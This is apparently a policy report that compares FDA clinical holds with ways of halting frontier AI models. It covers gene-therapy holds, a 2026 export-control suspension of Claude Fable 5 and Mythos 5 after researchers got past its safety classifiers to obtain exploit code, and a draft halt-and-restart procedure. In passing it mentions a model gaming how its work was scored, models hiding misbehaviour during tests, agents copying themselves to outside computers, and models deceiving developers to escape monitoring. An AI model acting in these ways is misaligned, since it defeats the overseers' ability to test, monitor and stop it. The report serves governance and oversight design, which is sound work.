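| FDA explains the hold in writing | 30 days from the order | The hold continues |
| Sponsor sends a complete response | None | The hold continues |
| FDA says that a response is incomplete | 14 days (drugs) or 30 days (biologics) | The hold continues |
| FDA answers a complete response | 30 days from receipt | The hold continues |
| FDA answers a formal appeal | A goal of 30 days | The hold continues |

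### What the 1997 law and the 1998 rule changed

The FDA had no deadline for answering a sponsor's request to lift a hold until Congress set one in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. The Act also wrote the clinical hold into statute, confirming a power the agency had been using under its own regulations.

The Act requires a written decision, with reasons, within 30 days of a sponsor's request to remove a hold. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) put this requirement into the regulations, but the 30 days begin only when the agency has both the request and a complete response. Read alone, the Act's deadline would cover more requests. But the Act also requires a request to include enough information to support removing the hold, and an agency that had to rule on a request without that information would refuse it.

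The 1998 rule also deleted a provision that allowed the terms of some holds to let a sponsor resume without hearing from the FDA, once it had made the required correction. The agency explained that a problem a sponsor could safely fix without FDA agreement didn't need a hold, and that such concerns were generally settled by discussion. The change took effect in April 1999 and made clear that a sponsor could not decide for itself that it had complied.

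Congress attached no penalty to the 30-day deadline. If the FDA is going to miss it, the agency telephones the sponsor to explain how far the review has progressed. But when Congress renewed the law that lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies, the agency promised to meet the deadline for at least 75 percent of complete responses in fiscal 1998 and 90 percent from 1999 to 2002. Its record on holds thus became part of the agreement that funded its reviewers. The targets counted only commercial INDs, so the legal deadline applied to university researchers without the added financial pressure.

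A deadline matters because officials have more to fear from a bad restart than from another month of delay. Without one, a regulator could keep a trial stopped indefinitely without deciding to, leaving the sponsor no decision to appeal. The 1997 law requires the FDA to respond but allows it to refuse. An AI agency would face the same temptation to wait, but if its orders lifted automatically when it missed a deadline, developers would have an incentive to overwhelm it with documents.

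### Who defines the criteria?

The regulation details the procedure for lifting a hold but specifies very little about what the sponsor must prove. The FDA authorizes a restart when the sponsor corrects the cited deficiencies or "otherwise satisfies the agency" that the trial can proceed. No rule sets how low the risk must be, how many animals a new study must include or how certain anyone must be about the cause of a death, so the FDA specifies what it requires case by case in the hold letter.

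When the FDA holds a trial because a document is missing, the criterion for lifting the hold is almost mechanical, and two competent reviewers would agree on whether the sponsor had met it. In fiscal 2013, 60 of the drugs centre's 125 holds on new applications involved product quality. In 22 of those 60, the sponsor had not supplied proper certificates of analysis, which report test results for a batch of the drug. Seven applications lacked all or much of the manufacturing section, and two sponsors had not said what was in their placebo.

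A sponsor can't correct a death and may never establish exactly what caused it, so it usually has to persuade the agency that the changed trial is acceptable. A data monitoring committee's stopping boundary is fixed before the results come in, but the FDA writes its demands after the harm, and the official who signs the letter normally judges the reply. Setting the terms afterward lets the agency respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but it also means a sponsor can't know in advance what a restart will require.

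### Appeals and long holds

A sponsor that thinks a hold is mistaken first raises it with the division that imposed it. The sponsor can ask for a meeting, bring its own consultants and suggest that the FDA invite outside experts, though the agency doesn't have to agree. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as unanswered letters. According to the FDA, if a scientific dispute continues, the sponsor can take it to the next level of management. FDAnews' *FDA Guidance Outlines Formal Dispute Appeal Process* (2017) reports that this route covers both full and partial holds.

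The trial stays stopped during the appeal. The original decision-maker's superior hears the appeal, so the sponsor gets a second opinion, though not an independent one. The sponsor has to weigh the month or more an appeal takes against running the study the division asked for.

If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may move the IND to inactive status. The sponsor can request this, or the agency can propose it and give the sponsor 30 days to object. Remaining stocks of the drug are then returned to the sponsor or disposed of. To start again, the sponsor must file a new plan and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can impose another hold. The agency may terminate the IND after five years of inactivity, so six years can pass between the start of the hold and termination by this route.

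The FDA can also reinstate an IND that it terminated without delay over an immediate and substantial danger. For reinstatement, the sponsor's new evidence must "eliminate such danger", which is a stricter test than satisfying the agency that a trial can proceed.

### Intellia's gene-editing treatment

Intellia Therapeutics was testing nex-z, a treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein made by the liver builds up in the heart or nerves. Nex-z is given as a single infusion and uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off the gene for that protein. More than 650 people with the heart form of the disease had joined the MAGNITUDE trial, and 47 with the nerve form had joined MAGNITUDE-2. The company estimated that 450 people had received nex-z, according to AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization*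 (2025).

One MAGNITUDE patient received the infusion on 30 September 2025 and then developed a severe liver injury. Liver enzymes in the blood reached grade 4, the highest grade short of death, and bilirubin, a waste product the liver normally clears, also rose. This met the pausing criteria in Intellia's protocols. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA lifts hold on Intellia trial* dates the pause to 29 October and reports that the patient later died. The FDA put both trials on hold.

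The FDA lifted the two holds separately. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) announced on 27 January that the FDA had lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE-2, 90 days after the pause. The hold on MAGNITUDE, in which the patient had died, lasted another 34 days, until 2 March. RARE Daily's *FDA Lifts Hold on Intellia’s Experimental Gene-Editing Therapy for ATTR-CM* (2026) reports that Intellia and the FDA had agreed on safety measures for both trials. Doctors would monitor patients' livers more closely and follow new guidance on steroids. MAGNITUDE would also exclude people whose heart disease had recently been unstable or whose hearts pumped out too little blood with each beat.

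These accounts all rely on Intellia's announcements, so an outsider can see the terms of the restart but not whether the agency had first asked for more.

The announced measures leave nex-z and its dose unchanged. Closer testing should catch a liver injury earlier, and the exclusions keep out patients who may be less likely to survive one. Intellia could not have shown by experiment that these measures were enough. If nex-z caused the death, one death among 450 treated patients suggests a risk of about one in 450, but the true risk could plausibly be as high as one in 95. Even if the measures made no difference and the risk stayed at one in 450, there would be a 37 percent chance of no deaths among the next 450 patients. Intellia would need to treat about 1,350 patients without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk had fallen below one in 450. The FDA must therefore have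 accepted a medical argument that the changes would help.

### Rocket's heart treatment

The trial of RP-A501, a gene therapy from Rocket Pharmaceuticals, resumed with a changed treatment. The therapy is for Danon disease, a rare inherited disorder that weakens the heart and usually kills boys and young men who don't get a transplant. The virus that delivers a working copy of the faulty gene can provoke a dangerous immune reaction, so patients also take drugs that suppress the immune system.

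Rocket had recently added another of these drugs, one that blocks an immune protein called C3. A patient in its Phase 2 trial then developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid leaks from blood vessels into surrounding tissue, and died of an infection. The FDA imposed a hold on 23 May 2025. Rocket said it was focusing its investigation on the added drug.

The FDA lifted the hold on 20 August, 89 days later. Rocket's announcement, again the only public account of the terms, described three changes:

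- The dose fell by 43 percent, from 67 trillion to 38 trillion copies of the gene per kilogram of body weight.
- Patients would no longer receive the C3 blocker as a routine precaution.
- The next three patients would be treated one at a time, at least four weeks apart.

The last change limits the harm if the first two don't work. Three patients are too few to show that the treatment is safe, because even if it still caused a severe reaction in one patient in three, there would be about a 30 percent chance that none of the three had one. But if the first patient became seriously ill, the doctors would have at least four weeks to notice before treating the second. The trial also changed the dose and the drug regimen together, so researchers won't be able to tell from a good result which one mattered, though this doesn't harm the patients.

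Lifting a hold is also provisional. In January 2026 the FDA put holds on Regenxbio's trials in a group of inherited disorders (NeurologyLive, *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Trial for Gene Editing Therapy Nex-Z*, 2026). By August it had halted testing of the company's treatment for one of them, Hunter syndrome, for the second time that year. Investigators had found masses on the spines of five treated patients (Alvarado, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*, 2026). Regulators can lift a hold in good faith and still need to reimpose it months later, so they should keep collecting safety data after the restart.

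### How long holds last

The FDA's drugs centre put 125 new applications on hold in fiscal 2013 and lifted 64 of those holds within a year, after a median of 111 days (range 32 to 341). The FDA may take up to 30 days to explain a hold and another 30 to answer the sponsor's response. At least 51 days of a 111-day hold would therefore go to something else, such as the sponsor's own work or a first response that the FDA rejected.

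The 111-day median is misleading because it covers only the 64 applications released within the year and leaves out the other 61. If all 125 are ranked by time on hold, the middle one is the 63rd, which was the second slowest of the 64 releases. The typical hold therefore lasted much longer than 111 days, perhaps nearly a year. Applications for rare-disease drugs did better, with 19 of 25 released within the year, compared with 45 of 100 for other drugs.

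The FDA imposed these holds before anyone had taken the drug under the new application, and most were unrelated to any injury. Even among the holds imposed for clinical reasons, more than nine in ten concerned weak safeguards in the plan, such as missing rules for when to stop dosing a patient.

Another sample, closer to the Intellia and Rocket cases, consists of 33 cell and gene therapy holds that companies announced between 2020 and 2022 (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024). An injury or death was the most common trigger, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the trial's protocol. About 80 percent had ended by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months. Some lasted more than 19 months.

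| | New drug applications, fiscal 2013 | Cell and gene therapies, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 125 | 33 |
| Lifted when the count ended | 51% | About 80% |
| Time on hold, for those lifted | Median 111 days | Average 6.2 months |
| Main gap | Excludes trials already running | Excludes holds that nobody announced |

Neither sample shows how many holds are never lifted. The 2013 count ended after a year, and the 61 applications still outstanding included some that their sponsors had withdrawn. In the later sample, a hold imposed in December 2022 had less time to be lifted than one from 2020. That sample also depends on companies choosing to announce their holds, so a private company that quietly abandoned a treatment would not appear in it. The figures establish only that between a fifth and a half of these holds were unresolved or abandoned when the counting stopped.

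Outsiders also can't judge whether the FDA lifted a hold for good reasons. Citeline's *Transparency On COVID Vaccine Clinical Holds Needed, Sharfstein Says* reported that Joshua Sharfstein, a former acting head of the agency, called on it during the pandemic to publish its reasons for holding vaccine trials and the data behind its decisions to lift the holds. His argument is stronger for a restart than for a stop, because a restart may expose people outside the company to the danger again.

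### The evidence that ends a hold

Sponsors use several kinds of evidence to get holds lifted, often in combination. The most convincing is evidence that they have found and removed the cause of the problem. For example, Health Advances (2023), a consultancy, attributes the FDA's 2018 hold on an early trial of Sarepta's muscular dystrophy treatment to traces of a DNA fragment in material from an outside supplier. The sponsor could test new batches for the fragment.

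The FDA may also ask for laboratory work when nobody has been hurt. Before it would allow trials of BEAM-201, a cancer treatment made from gene-edited immune cells, it wanted more data on whether the editing had rearranged the cells' DNA or cut it in the wrong places. It may ask the sponsor to choose a safer dose as well. During a partial hold on the cancer drug emavusertib, the FDA wanted more information about a toxic effect and a decision on the dose for the next phase. Patients who were benefiting could continue at 300 milligrams or less twice a day, OncLive reported.

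| Evidence | Medical example | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A cause found and removed | The DNA fragment in Sarepta's supplies | A flaw in training that rewarded deception, corrected and retested |
| A lower dose | RP-A501 at 57 percent of the earlier dose | An agent with fewer permissions or shorter tasks |
| Closer monitoring | More liver tests after nex-z | A monitor that can interrupt the agent |
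| New laboratory data | Checks for editing errors in BEAM-201 | New tests of the halted model in isolation |
| A narrower population | No patients with unstable hearts in MAGNITUDE | Access only for vetted customers |

An AI developer can often test a suspected cause more thoroughly than a drug company can. It can recreate the conditions in which a model misbehaved, run them thousands of times, correct the training and run them again without putting patients at risk. A halt must leave engineers enough access to do this. It may still be unclear whether the correction removed the tendency or only taught the model to hide it during tests.

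Closer monitoring transfers less well to AI. It helps nex-z patients because doctors can detect and treat a liver injury as it develops over days or weeks. An AI agent copying itself to outside computers may finish in minutes, and a monitor that only records the event would not help. Restricting access to vetted customers reduces misuse by outsiders but does not protect the developer's own systems from the model.

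Regulators should also be wary of a response that depends entirely on one kind of evidence. Rocket's restart combined a lower dose, a different drug regimen and a slow schedule, so patients had some protection even if the company was wrong about the cause.

### When the risk allowance is spent

All of this evidence addresses concerns that something is wrong with the trial. Work may also have to stop because a limit on total risk has been reached. Suppose ten launches have used up the year's risk allowance of one in 10,000 by September, and another developer then applies to release a model. The model's tests are complete, its safeguards work and its estimated risk is only one in a million. The halting body must still refuse, because the total would exceed the limit.

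That developer has no deficiency to correct, so a hold letter would have nothing to list. If it makes its model ten times safer, the release will use less of next year's allowance, but this year's is already gone, possibly all used by other companies. The nearest everyday parallel is the yearly radiation limit for nuclear plant workers. A worker who has reached the limit does other jobs until the next year begins, no matter how carefully the next task is planned.

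The ten earlier launches should still count against the risk allowance, even if developers object that none caused a catastrophe. If a body restored the allowance after each launch without a catastrophe, it would no longer limit the total risk. A developer could then make 1,000 launches, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent.

Three things could legitimately make room in the risk allowance before the period ends. First, a developer could withdraw a model early. If the body had counted a year of that model's operation as a risk of one in 100,000, spread evenly over the year, withdrawing it after six months would free half of that amount. This would not work for a model whose weights were public. Second, new evidence could show that an earlier estimate was too high, for example if researchers proved that the model lacked a feared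 capability. The body should be suspicious of such revisions when they come just as the allowance runs out. A few months without incident would not be enough evidence, since a risk of one in 10,000 almost always passes without incident. Third, whoever set the allowance could raise it openly and accept responsibility for the added danger.

The FDA's procedure offers no model for deciding how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear. A division director can judge whether a sponsor has fixed a technical deficiency, such as a contaminated batch, but this decision is not a technical one, and neither the AI developer nor its reviewer has the standing to make it.

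## Government powers to stop an AI model, and the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier AI model that was already on sale. The government had no power like the clinical hold, so it used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad.

### From release to suspension in three days

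Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems.

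Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Nolan cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. She also mentions a reported fear that Chinese users had gained access.

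On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models, and the company refused. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports different accounts of the day from the two sides. An official described hours of talks that began early in the day, while a source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat.

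At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required the company to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving any "foreign person" access to them, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. US citizens and lawful residents were still allowed to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

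Lutnick apparently intended the order to take the model offline. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the model couldn't stay available under the order, Lutnick replied, "That's the point" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Once And Future Fable #3*). Still, the order stopped the model worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality. A developer able to verify this could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans, including any criminals who knew the bypass.

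### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

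The company's later tests supported the narrow point. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. The company ran these tests itself, but it named the models, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so others could repeat the comparison.

A better argument for the order than the demonstration itself is that safeguards that failed once on an easy task might also fail on a harder one. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and a model much more capable than Haiku, and nobody could be sure within a day how widely the technique worked. That uncertainty would justify a short pause while testers found out, but not withholding the reason from the company whose engineers had to fix the problem.

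### The staged return

Lutnick partly lifted the control on 26 June. He exempted listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

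In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

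The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government testers had a high opinion of the earlier safeguards, even though a weakness in them had apparently prompted the order.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. These promises go well beyond fixing the fault that Amazon found.

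### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of a model in the same month without being ordered to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, whom Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as government-approved. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and called it a "short-term step". It had released the model more widely by 9 July. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez writes that the company complied under protest, and that the government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements dating from 2024.

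OpenAI could legally have refused the request, as Sarepta did when the FDA asked it to stop shipping Elevidys. But two weeks earlier Anthropic had refused a similar request and received an order within hours. OpenAI's compliance is therefore weak evidence that a developer would follow an evaluator's advice if it were not backed by the power to issue such an order.

### The directive compared with a clinical hold

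| | Clinical hold | June directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Law written for stopping trials | Export-control law, applied in a new way |
| Stated grounds | One or more from a published list | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, without particulars |
| Prior discussion | Required unless patients face immediate and serious risk | Some, but the two sides dispute how much |
| Written reasons | Brief at once, full within 30 days | No specific reasons in the letter |
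| Scope | Named studies; current patients may be allowed to continue | All foreign persons, including existing customers |
| Deadline for an answer | 30 days from a complete response | None reported |
| Appeal | To the next level of FDA management | None reported; a customer sued but got no ruling |
| Conditions for lifting | Listed in the hold letter | None reported; in force "until further notice" |

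The legal basis was weak. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two provisions. One covers products that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order also applied to citizens of close allies. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

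Both provisions help the government only if using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival could use enough of those answers to train its own model, but the essay finds that existing rules do not favour this argument.

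No court has decided whether the law requires a developer to obey the kind of letter the government sent. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June but dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send another such letter, and the developer that received it would face the same uncertainty.

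It is also unclear who assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that such a letter, unlike a licence, needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, disputes that there was a systematic evaluation. In *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), he writes that the officials who heard about the bypass had not taken part in the model's earlier safety tests. CAISI may have made a quick assessment, but if officials first heard of the bypass on Thursday, it had about a day to do so.

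Stopping quickly isn't a fault in itself, since an FDA official can halt a trial by telephone. But the FDA must then explain the hold in writing, which gives the sponsor something to correct or dispute. The public has no such explanation for the June directive. The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, so its wording and the legal provisions it cited are known. Perez still described it in October as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. The evidence behind the order remains hidden, so outsiders can't check whether CAISI found a danger that Anthropic missed, whether officials misread Amazon's report, or whether the company's poor relations with the administration played a part.

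The reasons for lifting the order are just as uncertain. On 12 June an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic had no power to meet that condition. Two weeks later Lutnick instead cited "significant progress" in talks, appropriate safeguards and the company's commitment to work with the government on future releases. He did not elaborate on the commitment, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own account gives most space to the classifier.

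A hold letter would have listed the bypass as a deficiency and cooperation on future models as a separate "nonhold" comment, which couldn't delay the restart. Because the government didn't separate the two, another developer can't tell whether it would need to improve its classifier or its relationship with the White House.

The controls lasted only 18 days, compared with about three months for the holds on Rocket's heart treatment and the first of Intellia's trials. Software is faster to change than a drug, and the stop was disruptive enough to attract immediate opposition. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. Some of the organizations that lost Mythos 5 had been using it to find flaws before attackers did. A narrower order could have let them keep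 access, much as the FDA can let a patient who is benefiting stay on a drug.

### What forty AI rules provide

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies for provisions on stopping AI. He included those that mainly govern AI and left out laws, such as vehicle codes, on older activities that now involve it. For each, he asked whether it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires the system to include a way to halt it.

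Only seven contain a binding requirement of any of these kinds: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The requirements differ greatly. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life, and the developer must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnamese authorities can require a system's suspension or recall after a serious incident. California's requirement has little to do with catastrophe. A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content.

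None of the forty specifies who may authorize a return to service or what evidence is required. The FDA's rules on restarting a trial also leave most of the evidence requirements to the hold letter, but they do specify who decides and how quickly.

The count of seven in forty has several limits. Perez accepts that his list is probably incomplete, and some of the laws on it are not yet in force. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and counting them as one would make the figure seven in 28. He also relied on unofficial translations of the Chinese and Vietnamese texts. Most importantly, the survey covers only rules written for AI, so it leaves out the export-control law that the United States actually used. It shows how rarely AI laws provide for stopping a model, but governments may have other powers that they have not yet tried to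 use on one.

Legal power may also be useless without a technical means of stopping the system. Perez separately analysed 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, using two language models to classify each one and resolving some of their disagreements himself. In about 80 percent of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Cases where a stop was possible in principle but absent usually lacked legal authority, but for systems acting on their own, 30 of 35 lacked a technical means.

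Those 30 cases included 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, so they are a poor guide to frontier models. The classification is also uncertain, since Perez changed five of the 24 difficult cases he rechecked, even though both language models had agreed on them. And a database of harms will miss many successful stops, because prevented accidents don't get reported.

### Powers in force in Europe and the United States

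The EU has the clearest power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only the European market. A developer could withdraw a model there and keep using it internally or selling it elsewhere.

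President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 ten days before the June directive. The order instructs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on this scheme disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models.

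Administration officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" this order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, and Mowshowitz points out that the voluntary scheme wasn't due to be in place until the end of July. If officials can respond to a supposed breach of a voluntary scheme with an export ban, developers have to treat the scheme as compulsory without knowing its rules.

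The government may be using this informal power more widely. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group wants Congress to legislate and doesn't list the releases, so the extent of the practice is uncertain. In September the president and leading AI executives signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends internal controls and outside audits but contains nothing about halting a model.

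State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Neither law authorizes anyone to stop a model because of such a report.

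### Pending bills and a lawsuit

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July would create the missing federal power. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder measure after a defined incident. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming.

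The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors licensed by the government. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton warns that the developers would pay these auditors. Monitoring committees have the same weakness because trial sponsors pay them, but the FDA later reviews the trials, and the auditors' work would have no equivalent review.

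ARI proposes a stricter limit on the government. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. To get the extension, they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the government would have had to take its case against Fable 5 to court by the evening of Monday 15 June or let the model return. The rule could end a justified halt too early, because evaluators may need more than three days to understand a new danger.

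Plaintiffs may also ask courts to halt AI development. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings about the danger. Perez counts 41 court-ordered stops of AI systems among his incidents, including one of facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. But a judge who halted frontier development would have to define what counts as development, and later decide when it could resume, under a law not written for either task.

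### Stopping a release and stopping a training run

Most of these powers take effect when a model reaches customers, and few would stop a developer from training it.

| Power | Status in December 2026 | Stops a release? | Stops training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Used in June; no court ruling | In practice, yes | Only work by foreign staff |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Yes, in the EU | No |
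| Executive Order 14,409 | In force | No | No |
| California and New York reporting laws | In force; from January 2027 | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Yes, after an incident | Not among its listed measures |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| California lawsuit | Pending | If the court agrees | If the court agrees |

The June letter came closest to interfering with development, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they were working on. But their American colleagues could continue, and two weeks later the government exempted the foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. A rule like this would be poorly suited to halting a dangerous training run, because it restricts access by citizenship and doesn't stop the computers doing the training.

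Developers have interrupted training themselves. Anthropic disclosed in August that in February it had rolled back some of the training of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. In April it froze some of its training environments. Also in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

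The public learned of Anthropic's two interruptions months later. Unlike a drug sponsor, which must file its plans before a first trial, a US AI developer doesn't have to file plans before a training run, so even an agency with the power to stop a run might not know it had started.

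## Drafting a halt and restart procedure for frontier AI

A body that can halt AI work has to settle its procedure before the first emergency, while nobody knows whose work it will stop. The draft below assumes that the body has the power to stop a developer, by contract or by law, and that the developer can't dismiss its members. It starts from the rules Rosenbacke and colleagues list for their proposed supervising team. Those rules would fix what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. They include a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal. Every override and every limit on the team's access would become public, and the team would record its decisions not to act so that others could review them.

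The list leaves the details open. Ten steps could supply them:

1. The rules list the events that require a stop. The body may also stop work over a danger that nobody listed.
2. One duty officer can order an emergency stop, which lapses after 72 hours unless a panel of the body's members extends it.
3. The order names the models, activities and computer systems it covers.
4. The developer brings running systems to a safe state that it has rehearsed, and preserves the records.
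5. The officer gives a brief reason at once. If the panel extends the stop, it lists in writing what the developer must correct.
6. The developer answers every item on the list, and a named executive signs the answer.
7. The body replies within five working days if testers can check the correction directly, and otherwise within 30 days. Work stays stopped until the body approves a restart.
8. Work resumes in stages, each with its own conditions for stopping again.
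9. The developer can appeal, but the stop stays in force during the appeal.
10. The body records every serious warning on which it chose not to act, and outsiders review those records.

### When to stop

The most precise trigger for a halt is a single event, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should have no connection, because two people reading the same log will agree that it happened. Other dangers can be detected only by counting, so the list of triggers also needs thresholds for rates, such as the number of times agents try to get around a restriction per 1,000 tasks.

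*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes combining slow and fast triggers. Averages over the previous weeks or months would set the ordinary level of safeguards, and a model that crossed a threshold declared in advance would face tighter controls at once. A developer can't easily game an average by behaving well on one day, and the threshold catches a sudden jump in ability that the average would hide.

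No list will be complete, so the duty officer also needs discretion. But an officer who has only discretion must justify each stop from scratch to a developer with a schedule to keep. A rule to pause when in doubt would make this easier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that the company adopted for its own staff. After the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

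Many warnings call for a milder response than a full stop. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security think tank IST, grades loss of control over AI from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). A halting body could attach a response to each level, from a written question to a full stop. In the procedure Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, a concern goes first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to the independent body, and it moves up automatically if nobody answers within a time limit.

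### The first 72 hours

ARI would let only senior federal officials in named offices order an emergency halt. That makes a prominent person accountable for the decision, but such a person may be hard to reach and brief at night. A duty officer can act faster, and the halt's short duration limits the damage from a mistake. The power should belong to a post with a deputy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists OpenAI's head of safety systems and its head of ethics among several recent departures, and a procedure that relied on one trusted individual would have failed when that person left.

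The right length for the stop depends on what the body must prove to extend it. The 72-hour limit, which ARI also proposes, would work better with a lower standard of proof than ARI's, such as reasonable grounds to think the danger remains. If a contract leaves the decision to extend to a government department with nobody on call, two weeks is more realistic.

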